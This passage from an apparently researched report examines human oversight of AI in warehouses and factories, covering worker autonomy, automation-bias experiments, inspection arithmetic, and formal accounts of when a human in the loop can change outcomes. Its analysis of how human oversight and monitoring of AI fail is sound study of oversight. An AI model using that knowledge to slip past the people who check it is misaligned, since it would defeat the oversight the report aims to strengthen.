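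Some crew chiefs apparently also detect equipment faults. According to Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule*, a crew chief may recognise that a suction cup has torn and contact maintenance before anyone at the warehouse notices. This requires seeing a pattern in several failed picks, as a supervisor in Sheridan and Hennessy's sense would. Seeing that pattern must be difficult when requests from 30 robots arrive in one stream, because any one robot needs help only about every four minutes.

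Somebody also has to be in the building. The company says crew chiefs can correct more than 98% of the problems remotely. With 20 robots and some 300 requests an hour, the remainder could be up to six an hour. The company's examples of difficult cases include rubbish from packages that have fallen apart and long pieces of paper tangled with parcels. A click may get the robot past these, but someone on site has to clear them from the conveyor.

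The company gives two accounts of how long it will need crew chiefs. In the video transcript *Robots work. People rule*, they can act as "training wheels" while the AI learns, which suggests they will eventually be unnecessary. But Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that the founders had assumed AI would never be good enough by itself. The company's article on its "bet" gives reasons. Some items turn up too rarely for a model to learn them in time, the mix of parcels can change faster than engineers can affordably retrain the model, and some failures are mechanical. The two accounts are compatible if crew chiefs teach the software to handle each new kind of parcel and new kinds keep arriving.

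Other companies are less willing to emphasize the human helper. *InLoop Robotics*, Y Combinator's profile of a start-up, promises "warehouses without human labor" and, a few sentences later, a remote human operator for failures the robots can't recover from.

### When the machine cannot simply wait

A picking robot can stand still for ten seconds with little consequence, but a driverless vehicle that stops on an airport apron may hold up an aircraft, and one that fails to stop may hit it. In *Automating Logistics Operations*, Papagni, Zafari and colleagues (2024) studied what people expected of such vehicles at four European sites. These were the port of Rotterdam, Oslo airport, a factory and logistics hub in Gunskirchen, Austria, and a research facility in Seibersdorf, Austria, that reproduces loading areas. The vehicles were a port tug, a tow truck, a lorry and a forklift, and each could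 run by itself, under remote control or with a driver.

The researchers asked 28 people to imagine being in charge of three vehicles, then showed them videos of the software an operator would use. Many participants thought the vehicles still needed near-constant supervision, especially in snow, fog or traffic. Interviewees at the airport worried about vehicles that stop for every minor obstacle, and wanted a way to switch quickly to manual driving. They expected the operator to watch road conditions, weather and the state of each vehicle, and thought the operator might have to take the controls. It would be hard for one person to monitor dozens of vehicles this way.

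Several interviewees saw remote operation as a step towards full automation. Some thought it would be a better job than driving because it was safer and more comfortable. Others expected operators to become bored and lazy and to lose their feel for what was happening on the ground, or doubted that remote operation would be efficient if operators had to intervene often. All the interviewees had links to the project that was developing the vehicles. Ten were developers or manufacturers and only three worked directly in logistics operations, so the fear of boredom is mostly a prediction by people who would not do the job. Papagni and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no union representatives.

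### Software that sets the task and the pace

Most warehouse workers get their tasks from software. A warehouse management system records every item and its location. When orders arrive, it breaks them into tasks, puts the tasks in sequence and assigns them to workers. A handheld scanner or headset gives a worker the next location and the number of items to take. The worker goes there, scans, picks and confirms. The system then logs the action and gives the worker the next task. In "goods-to-person" systems, the worker stays at a workstation while conveyors bring the bins, and a screen shows how many items to take from each.

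Compared with the operator of the manual tank, a picker has kept only the last step, carrying out the action.

*Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) reports 152 interviews with workers and managers at nine companies in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom, and another 85 with unions, technology suppliers and other outside organisations. All nine companies used a warehouse management system. AI had not yet had a prominent effect on the quality of work there, so the findings mostly concern conventional software, though the researchers expect AI to become a larger part of that software.

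They found that the software left little room for initiative. The head of a Belgian automation supplier told them the aim was "to remove knowledge-dependence from warehousing". A Polish consultant estimated that a new worker could start after an hour's training on the device and a tour, and work reasonably efficiently within a week. A worker at a goods-to-person station said, "You stop thinking after a while". A student, by contrast, liked having clear instructions and little pressure, but wouldn't have wanted the job as a career.

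The machines save people effort. One British worker's daily steps fell from about 20,000 to between 1,000 and 2,000. But people at the workstations stand still and repeat a few movements at a pace they don't choose. Pickers who walk also leave a record through their scans, and one said that if a picker went 15 or 20 minutes without a scan, managers would ask what they had been doing.

Managers can use the same data in different ways. One company set its productivity targets for whole teams, and workers there reported less stress and more willingness to help each other. Where pay included individual bonuses, workers hesitated to ask a colleague to help with a heavy lift because helping would reduce the colleague's output.

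Lee and Hassel (2026), in *Improving Working Conditions in German Warehouse Logistics*, found similarly mixed effects in 48 interviews. Technology could reduce physical strain, but it could also increase monitoring, monotony and stress, and reduce workers' autonomy. The study belongs to the same research project as Zanoni and colleagues' study, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between independent teams would be.

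### Refusing or correcting an instruction

A worker at a Belgian car-parts warehouse said that the system plans routes for speed and ignores weight, so workers end up lifting heavier loads. The worker has information that would improve the route but can't pass it on through a scanner that only accepts confirmation. Managers may not be able to fix the problem either. At another Belgian warehouse, a manager called the system "a black box" because an outside company develops and maintains it. Managers there could ask for a change but didn't know whether it was possible. A correction might therefore have to go from the worker to a manager and then to the supplier, and the worker would have lifted the box long before it was made.

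The evidence on refusing a single instruction is mostly indirect. Workers who could be dismissed for poor figures told Zanoni and colleagues that they were anxious and felt they had to keep up their speed even when tired. A Polish union representative complained that the hourly target stays the same when somebody is ill. A works council representative at a German warehouse, where agency workers made up about a quarter of the staff, told Lee and Hassel that employers can request such workers or send them away from one day to the next. Agency workers may be free to object to a task, but the employer can stop using them without having to dismiss them.

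Workers have a little more influence before their employer installs a system. In Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom, employers must inform and consult workers when new technology substantially changes how they work. Workers' representatives can't veto the technology, even in Belgium, where they are strongest. Only two of the six British and Polish companies involved workers in decisions about such technology. In Germany, only about 10% of warehouses have a works council, and employers rarely involve those councils early.

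One of the exceptions was a British supermarket company, which had agreed with the union that new technology should benefit the workforce. An operations manager took workers to see a robotic picking arm. They thought it worked reasonably well but wasn't what they needed, and the company didn't buy it. This comes closer to an equal say than anything in the factory studies. But unlike a picker who thinks the next instruction is wrong, these workers acted as a group, had a manager's support, and were rejecting a machine that nobody yet depended on.

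### What people in Dutch warehouses talked about

In *The Ethics of Developing, Implementing, and Using Advanced Warehouse Technologies*, Hosseini, Nyholm and Le Blanc (2024) studied which values mattered to the people who design, buy and use these systems. In early 2021 and early 2022, they interviewed four engineers, four technology advisers, eight team leaders and other managers, and seven operators from three Dutch warehouses and one technology supplier. They sorted the answers into nine kinds of effect: economic results, health, opportunities for development, job autonomy, technical complexity, employees' voice, job security, privacy and effects on society.

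People in all the groups said that operators had lost autonomy. An adviser at the supplier described a "prevailing notion that operators do not need autonomy", and disagreed with it. One engineer pointed out that European law and guidelines cover physical strain, while autonomy gets less attention. A designer can therefore meet every ergonomic requirement without giving the operator any decisions to make.

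Dealing with exceptions gave most operators little of their autonomy back. Specialist technicians and some senior operators handled breakdowns, but the companies didn't let junior operators solve complex faults, both for safety reasons and because the machines were expensive and these operators lacked the knowledge. Some senior operators learned to supervise robots, but even they found little left to learn once they knew the new system.

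Operators also had only an indirect role in development. One expected to be told about a new system and to report errors to a team leader once it was running. Engineers and advisers thought that most operators weren't interested in design, and one engineer admitted that asking for input creates an obligation to use it, which isn't always feasible. Waiting until later to involve operators may be risky. For *From Implementation to Acceptance*, Bosch, Caris and colleagues interviewed 20 warehouse workers about mobile robots that carry pallets. Their early findings suggest that a bad experience during testing can make workers sceptical or lead them to reject the robots completely.

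Hosseini and colleagues had hoped to draw up a list of ethical values from the interviews, but couldn't. Most participants showed little explicit ethical reflection, and some said they had never considered which values mattered for technology at work. One adviser asked aloud whether it was ethical to track each worker's speed and mistakes, then immediately answered, "Yes, it is part of your job".

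The researchers conclude that interviews need supplementing with general ethical principles. They also acknowledge that their questions may not have guided people towards ethics, and that operators may not speak freely about the drawbacks of technology. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that operators raise ethical concerns without calling them "values". An operator who says the work has become boring, or that it is a pity not to be involved, is complaining about how the company treats people. The interviews are better evidence that warehouses don't usually discuss such complaints as ethical questions than that people have no ethical concerns.

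### Which meanings fit

A picker takes part in every pick but may decide nothing all day. Judging a human in the loop by how often the person acts would still rank the picker far above a crew chief, who takes part in about one pick in 66 and makes a small decision each time.

The table compares both jobs with the six meanings found in manufacturing. Neither the crew chief nor the picker is in command, because managers and suppliers decide whether to use the system and how to configure it. Whether their involvement amounts to effective oversight also depends on how much time, information and authority they have.

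| Meaning | Crew chief who helps picking robots | Worker who follows the warehouse system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver | No: the robot makes most picks without asking | No: the worker confirms that a task is done, not that it was a good idea |
| Monitor | Partly: a live picture is available, but requests direct most of the work | No: managers use the system to monitor the worker |
| Teacher | Yes, if engineers use the stored answers for training | Not deliberately, though every scan supplies data |
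| Exception handler | Yes: this is the main job | Rarely, except for some senior operators |
| Measured worker | Not part of the role as the company describes it | Partly: the system measures output, but not how tired the worker is |
| Participant in design | No sign of it in the company's accounts | Seldom: the supermarket workers who turned down the picking arm are an exception |

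## When can the person change the outcome?

A warehouse picker takes part in every pick but decides little, so taking part is evidently not enough to change the outcome. Researchers have tried to identify what else a person needs. Some analyse the concept of oversight, while others give people a machine that is sometimes wrong and count how often they notice.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

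In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if some action would avert the risk and the person knows about that action, can take it and wants to. They conclude that an effective overseer must simultaneously have "sufficient causal power with regard to the system and its effects", "suitable epistemic access to relevant aspects of the situation", self-control, and fitting intentions for the role.

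| Condition | On the shop floor | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The operator can stop the machine, run it by hand or reverse its decision in time to matter | A scanner accepts only a confirmation |
| Epistemic access | The operator knows what the machine is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it | A screen shows the failure rate but no photographs |
| Self-control | The operator can pay attention, choose an action and carry it out | The shift is so dull that anybody's mind would wander |
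| Fitting intentions | The operator wants to prevent the harm, and no other aim gets in the way | Every reversal counts against the shift's output target |

The person must have real power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. An option can be unattractive but still real, such as halting a whole production line for no good reason. The Belgian picker's objection to a route is close to a pseudo-option because it comes too late to matter.

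Self-control has a fairly technical meaning here. An operator who sees a robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control, but an operator who hasn't slept lacks it, even with the same button and a clear view.

The workplace affects all four conditions. Time pressure can leave a person without the power to act or the knowledge of what to do. Having to justify decisions can make people more careful, but if only overrides require a report, they may accept a wrong output to avoid writing one.

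Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient", "suitable" and "fitting" vague, because sorting castings requires less than guarding a reactor. They don't specify how much is enough, so an employer can use the list to find out what is missing but needs measurements to know whether the oversight works.

### Twenty seconds and four stations

Ethicists on an EU-funded project to bring AI into heavy industry came across an operator who had little time to make adjustments. The operator fed a continuous ribbon of material from a pallet onto a conveyor, which carried it to a hopper for mixing. The plan was to aim a camera at the ribbon and have AI warn the operator in advance about twists and inconsistencies. When the ethicists asked about the work, they learned that the operator had about 20 seconds to make an adjustment and had to move back and forth between four feeding stations.

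The ethicists advised against giving the operator AI warnings to check unless the plant could slow the feed. The industrial and technical partners discussed this and dropped the use case. On a later visit, the ethicists saw the operator moving constantly between the feeders, a forklift and a control panel, and going up and down stairs to look at other machines.

This operator had the power to straighten a ribbon and presumably wanted to. The plan would nominally have put a human in the loop for every warning, but it did not account for the time the operator would need to read a warning, judge whether it was right and get to the correct station, possibly while another station also needed attention.

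The visit confirmed that the operator was busy, but it didn't show that the warnings would have done harm. A reliable alarm that came early enough might have saved some of the walking. Nobody tested that, and a warning that the operator has to double-check is an extra task.

In the same project, one company wanted to judge an AI tool by product quality at the end of a section of the line, some distance from where the operator would use the tool. AI was also changing other parts of the line, so nobody could have told whether the operator, the tool or something else caused a change in quality. The ethicists recommended measuring as close to the operator as practical. Otherwise, a company can't tell whether its human in the loop changes anything.

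### The cracks that nobody reviews

Inspection usually allows more time. Suppose the foundry casts 10,000 pump housings in an eight-hour shift and 1% of them are cracked. The model flags 90% of the cracked housings and 5% of the sound ones. An inspector reviews every flagged housing and no others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cracked (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Sound (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

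The inspector gets 90 + 495 = 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15%, are right. Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, so each flag can have

28,800 / 585 ≈ 49 seconds

if the inspector takes no breaks and has no other work. That is generous for looking at a photograph, though less so for turning a casting under a lamp. It also depends heavily on the false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of sound housings, there would be 1,080 flags and 27 seconds for each.

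The ten cracked housings that the model passed never reach the inspector, so the inspector cannot bring the number of escaped cracks below ten, even with more skill, care or time. The foundry could have the inspector also check 200 unflagged housings at random each shift, but with ten cracked ones among 9,415, this would find only about one crack every five shifts. The sample would help estimate how often the model misses cracks, but it would catch very few of them.

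Suppose the inspector falls behind and handles one flag in five without reading it. Those flags cover 117 housings, of which on average 18 are cracked and 99 are sound. If the inspector confirms them all, the foundry remelts 99 good housings and no more cracked ones escape. If the inspector dismisses them all, 18 more cracked housings go to the machine shop, for a total of 28. Dismissing is the tempting choice because an inspector who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 85% of the time.

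If the foundry had no inspector and scrapped every housing the model flagged, the same ten cracked housings would escape, and none of the other 90 would. So the inspector can't reduce the number of escaped cracks and can only increase it, but can save sound housings from scrap. At €20 each, saving 495 of them is worth €9,900 a shift. Leaving wages aside, if an escaped crack costs €180, the inspector could wrongly release 55 cracked housings a shift before the foundry would have done better to scrap every flagged housing. If an escaped crack costs €1,980 because a leak ruins the customer's motor, the limit is five.

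If flagged housings instead continue down the line unless the inspector removes them, the inspector can stop up to 90 cracked housings. But when a company says its inspectors catch the model's mistakes, it usually means false alarms, unless the inspectors also check the parts the model passed.

### Siemens workers with a score and with a heatmap

The calculation assumed that the inspector judges correctly whenever he or she looks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, measured how accurately experienced workers judge. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience each approved or rejected the same 200 circuit boards from images. Of these boards, 28 were defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and an AI quality score from 0 to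 100. They were told that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where a defect might be.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers with only the score reached 88.6%, and those who also had the heatmap reached 96.3%. The AI alone would have reached 95.6%. The published percentages correspond to roughly these average numbers of errors:

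| Who decided | Defective boards approved, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers with the score | 5 | 8 |
| The AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score and the heatmap | 2 | 1 |

When the AI showed only a score, adding an experienced worker more than doubled the number of errors. The main problem was that workers overruled the AI when it was right. They overruled 6.5% of its correct verdicts, or about 13 boards each, while workers with heatmaps overruled only 1.4%. A worker who sees a low score and no obvious fault has to search the entire board or guess, whereas one with a heatmap can look at the marked spot. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the better decisions took no extra time.

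The heatmap also helped workers catch the AI's mistakes. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of its wrong verdicts, against 86.4% for workers with the score alone. But the AI made only about five mistakes, so those percentages rest on very few images. They also imply that workers with heatmaps usually found the two defects the AI had missed, but let through about two that it had caught. They could find the missed defects because they looked at every board. The foundry's inspector sees only flagged parts, so he or she could not catch a defect the AI had missed.

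This is the best evidence available that human review can improve industrial inspection, because real workers did a close copy of their job. The task was still easier than a normal shift, since one board in seven was defective, far more than these workers would normally see, and it lasted at most 35 minutes. The researchers left eight of the original 56 participants out of the main analysis, six because they ran out of time and two because they had approved every board. Including them did not overturn the result, but in a factory that relies on review, defects would still get past any worker who approves everything.

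Heatmaps don't always make people better at spotting a machine's errors. In a parallel experiment by the same researchers, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, mainly because they overruled fewer of the machine's correct verdicts. They also overruled slightly fewer of its wrong verdicts, 50.8% with the heatmap and 57.7% without it.

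### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) used pictures of chocolate moulds to study what happens when an AI's explanation is wrong. Each mould held 81 bars, and participants had up to five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. They received a simulated AI's verdict beforehand. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers deliberately placed some boxes on an intact bar when the real fault was elsewhere in the mould.

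In the second and better controlled of the two experiments, with 30 participants, a correct box cut the error rate from 32.7% to 1.9%, while a misplaced box raised it from 29.3% to 54.1%. In the trials with a misplaced box, the AI had correctly judged the chocolate faulty, so participants would have done better to believe the verdict and ignore the box. Many instead checked the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the whole mould was fine.

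Eye tracking showed that this happened because participants searched less outside the misplaced box. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box, and looked directly at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

Across all trials, the boxes still cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were in the right place. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that boxes around the supposed target also helped people search for a letter among distractors, even when only half the boxes were correct. A company that tracked only the average error rate would see a clear improvement and might not notice that people now missed one kind of fault more often.

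These error rates are not good estimates for a real chocolate factory. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, two-thirds of the moulds contained a fault, and the AI gave a wrong answer or a wrong explanation in 30% of trials. Faults are much rarer in real factories, which makes attention harder to sustain. Even in this experiment, which showed a new picture every few seconds, the researchers replaced one participant who fell asleep.

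### How far automation bias reaches

The chocolate inspectors who trusted a box too much showed a form of automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with new AI tools, but its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The bias could therefore be weaker or stronger in factories than in the laboratory.

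There is some reason to expect less automation bias from experts doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine paid online crowd workers, who earn more by hurrying, to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did a real task and still showed the bias, it was much weaker.

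Expertise can help people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

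The effort of disagreeing also seems to matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. This was an office task, but the lesson is easy to apply at a foundry bench. If "accept" takes one key and "reject" opens a form with six fields, workers will probably reject fewer wrong suggestions, making the model look more accurate than it is.

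Sending only doubtful cases to a person doesn't avoid the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at non-industrial questions on which a model had low confidence, where a human opinion should be worth most. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted the right ones 77% of the time and the wrong ones 61% of the time. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answer. An exception handler might therefore judge a casting better without seeing the model's score. Sterz and colleagues mention a milder version, in which people decide before they see the output, although users tend to like such systems less.

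Designers can also choose which kind of mistake they leave for people to fix. In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) turned old maintenance flowcharts into data that software can search. Their program draws a connection between two steps only when it detects an arrowhead. About 85% of the connections it drew were correct, but it found only 55% of those that existed. They argue that this suits human review because people notice a gap more readily than a plausible error, but they didn't test this with reviewers. The idea makes sense for a flowchart, where a box with no arrow looks unfinished. It would work badly in inspection, where nothing distinguishes a cracked housing that the model missed from the other unflagged housings on the conveyor.

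### A kitchen-hood factory that looks less

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on a working production line at the Silverline factory in Turkey, where a robot arm photographs cooker hoods. A model marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and an operator decides whether to accept the hood. The model was only about 85% accurate, mainly because it mistook the lit icons on white hoods for defects. The developers considered this acceptable for the pilot because the operator visually checks every flagged region.

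That is a sensible way to handle false alarms about icons, but it doesn't help with scratches the model never flags. The published results give the model's overall accuracy but not how many defects it missed, so it is hard to tell how much this limitation matters here.

Operators looked at the hood 82% less often than before. The developers count this as a success because they had set out to reduce eye strain, and operators did report significantly lower mental demand. The time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. But fewer operators and fewer looks also mean fewer chances to notice something the model didn't flag, even though the developers' reason for tolerating the model's errors in the pilot was that an operator was there.

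Several operators said they felt less directly engaged once the robots took over part of the task, and they were wary of delegating quality decisions to AI. They also scored lower on readiness to use technology with the new system than without it. Ünal and colleagues expect acceptance to grow with familiarity, and it may, but the experience of the mammography readers suggests that some of that wariness is worth keeping.

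### Losing practice at the hardest part

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators the hardest tasks while taking away their practice, so this kind of arrangement could get worse over time. She pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't stay effective for much more than half an hour when watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The usual solution is an automatic alarm, but then it's unclear who would notice if the alarm failed.

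Checking the machine's decisions is also hard. Companies install computers to decide faster or weigh more variables than a person can, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The results can look acceptable while a fault grows, because a good controller can compensate for it. If a pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each day, and the tank level stays on target until the valve can't open any further.

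Bainbridge's point about practice applies to knowledge as well as manual skill, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first operators of an automated plant gained that knowledge during the years they ran it by hand, but their successors never acquire it. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, since their operators get the least practice, and this adds costs for companies that automated to save on labour.

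This conclusion comes from reasoning, not from measurements of how fast skills fade, and it applies to some skills more than others. The foundry's inspector still gets plenty of practice judging flagged housings, at 585 a shift, but loses practice in finding cracks that haven't been flagged.

Experiments in simulated control rooms test what happens when a person has to take over. For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and gave different groups different kinds of support. In the hardest scenario, a cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. Only a colleague out in the plant could repair it, so the person in the control room could only hold off the consequences, by keeping the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

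In that scenario, people whose system filtered out less important alarms failed significantly less often than those who got every alarm. In the two simpler scenarios, filtering did not significantly change the failure rate. These results fit the condition of epistemic access, because both groups had the same controls and the filter only made the important alarms easier to see.

In another comparison on the same simulator, some people had an AI adviser that diagnosed the fault and recommended settings. When the automatic nitrogen supply failed, they switched it to manual after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for people without the adviser. In the scenario with the alarm flood, the adviser made no significant difference, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also knew that something was about to go wrong, whereas operators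 on a night shift after a quiet month would not.

### Stopping, deciding and taking part

Whether the person can change the outcome depends largely on when the system requests their input and how it uses the answer. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, made this precise using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here, the program is the automated system and the oracle is the person. The paper covers only people involved while a system is running, so it excludes someone who labels training photographs.

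The definition turns on what they call a real query. A question to the person is real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. If a picker's scanner asks "Is this route OK?" and issues the same route whatever the picker says, the query isn't real. The possibility of stopping the machine doesn't count as an output either. They then distinguish three set-ups:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the system asks no real queries. For an input *x*, it produces *g(x)*, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
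- In *endpoint action*, the system asks one real query and stops. It turns *x* into a question *r(x)*, and the output is the person's answer, *f(r(x))*.
- In *involved interaction*, the system asks several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. Each question can depend on the earlier answers.

An operator who watches the foundry's gate and can only halt the conveyor is doing trivial monitoring. An inspector who decides where a doubtful housing goes is taking an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the inspector might request a second photograph from the left, in which the model detects a line. The inspector says it's a surface mark from the mould, and the model then prompts the inspector to decide whether to recheck the last 50 housings from that mould.

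The scheme settles an old ambiguity about approval by classifying it according to what "reject" does. If "reject" only means that the machine produces nothing, the approver is a trivial monitor, however often they press the button, but if it sends the housing to a different exit, the query is real. Two foundries with the same screen and the same two buttons could therefore belong in different classes.

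"Trivial" describes the person's effect on the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. In a factory, it is often the most important one, because stopping a robot before it hits somebody greatly changes the outcome. The theory's oracle also answers instantly. The operator at the feeding stations would count as an oracle, but in practice had about 20 seconds to answer. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people don't work like oracles, noting that 20 yes-or-no questions can be equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, about a million, but a person could handle only the questions.

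To cover what the mathematics leaves out, they add five categories of failure, based on consultations with start-ups and checked against the literature:

| Where the failure lies | A shop-floor example |
| --- | --- |
| The machine | A highlight marks an intact bar of chocolate |
| The process and workflow | The operator has too little time to check a warning |
| The interface | An alarm doesn't make clear what is wrong |
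| The person | The inspector is tired, or trusts the score too much |
| Outside pressures | Output targets discourage anyone from stopping the line |

Failures often combine. The main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver could brake or take over, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying what it had detected. It gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react at all. The driver's inattention was partly to blame, but an attentive driver who waited for the warning would also have been too late.

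Chiodo and colleagues recommend more than trivial monitoring where possible and favour involved interaction, because more real queries give the person more influence and break one large black box into several small ones. The experiments suggest some caution, since the Siemens workers who saw only a score had a real query on every board and did worse than the AI alone. Chiodo and colleagues also acknowledge that more queries mean more work, which gives people more chances to get tired or answer without thinking.

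They also describe what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. With an endpoint action, it is clear who made the final decision, but everything before it may be opaque. With involved interaction, a log of questions and answers helps explain the result. But if a cracked housing passes inspection after eight exchanges, it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the inspector's third answer, the model's fifth question or the way one led to the other. Changing one answer and rerunning the process wouldn't settle this, because the later questions and the inspector's replies might also have changed.

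The difficulty is real, but "unavoidable" is too strong. The claim rests on an informal argument about long chains of decisions, not on a proof from the definitions. The Siemens heatmap is also a partial counterexample. It showed workers where the model had found something suspicious, and because each worker still made one decision per board, responsibility for that decision was as clear as with the score alone. The heatmap didn't show how the model worked internally, but it was enough for workers to slightly improve the results instead of making them worse.

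## Does a person in the loop justify the design?

Suppliers of industrial AI often cite a person in the loop as a reason to accept their systems. Tulip, which sells software for running factories, writes in its marketing that AI models can make confident errors and that a human in the loop acts as a "safety valve", catching those errors before they cause injuries, scrap or damaged equipment. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026) is also marketing, which MIT Technology Review's custom-content arm, Insights, produced with the industrial software company AVEVA. It presents a survey in which 65% of executives ranked operational risk among their top concerns, followed shortly by a reassurance from AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy. He expects AI to remain mostly an adviser for the foreseeable future and compares it to SCADA, the software many plants already use to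 monitor and control equipment. The S stands for supervisory, he says, "and supervisory means there's a human in the middle".

Dayan Rodriguez, Microsoft's corporate vice-president for manufacturing and mobility, recommends "autonomy with guardrails" in *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a trade-press article in Manufacturing Today. Companies would introduce this autonomy in stages and keep people for critical decisions.

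These statements show how suppliers use the idea, but not whether the person catches anything. Tan and Hoffmann (2026) are researchers at ABB, which itself supplies industrial AI. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, they write that industrial companies' guidelines on AI ethics shared three goals: to win customers' trust, to look trustworthy to society and to prevent unnecessary regulation. A promise of human oversight can serve all three whether or not the oversight works.

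Behind the suppliers' statements is an argument that none of them spells out:

1. A person can intervene before the system's error does harm.
2. That person will intervene when needed.
3. That person is answerable for the result.
4. So the design is acceptable.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else about the design matters, not even its effect on the person who has to fill the role.

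### Errors that never reach the person

Tulip's design advice undercuts its own claim that a person can intervene. It suggests that the system might process an item automatically and notify the worker when the model is more than 95% confident, and send the item to a worker for review when confidence is below 70%. The confident errors that the person is supposed to catch would then go through with only a notification. They would include the foundry's hairline crack, which the model confidently missed with a score of 0.01.

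In Tulip's best example of a human catching a problem, the worker finds it by handling the raw material, not by reviewing the model's output. A batch has slightly different chemical properties, which could lead the AI to produce thousands of bad parts. The worker notices that the material "feels waxy", overrides the model and adjusts the settings. The example is imaginary but believable. If a plant moved the same worker to a screen, it would lose this safeguard while still having a human in the loop.

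Whether a person can intervene therefore depends on the error. A supplier who relies on a person being able to intervene should say which errors reach someone and how long that person has to act.

### Intervening at the wrong moment

People also have to intervene at the right times, and automation bias is only one reason why they may not. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and makes them stop at mandatory checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants still expressed high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. The study measured stated trust rather than what participants let through, and office software is very different from industrial equipment. Still, participants expressed this trust even though the system had the kind of checkpoints a designer might add to make people careful.

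Operators may also intervene too readily. Tan and Hoffmann write that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch off software the first time it produces false output they can't explain. They also describe how an operator could create a hazard by asking an AI assistant how to run a chemical process in an unsafe condition that looks more profitable. The assistant might answer from its knowledge of similar plants.

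Counting interventions doesn't solve the problem. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose the foundry's model gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong, and a manager requires the inspector to overrule 50 of the verdicts (5%) to prove that the review is real. Even an inspector who finds all 20 errors has to overturn 30 correct verdicts to reach the target. The foundry then has 30 errors, compared with 20 if it had no inspector.

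Green argues that if people trust an algorithm only with many overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it. Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, where people tended to make results worse by overruling algorithms. The Siemens workers also made results worse by overruling the AI when they had only a score, but they slightly outperformed it when they also had a heatmap. So Green was too pessimistic in concluding that explanations don't improve oversight, at least for experienced people checking physical objects. But the explanations have to be good, as the misplaced boxes on the chocolate moulds showed.

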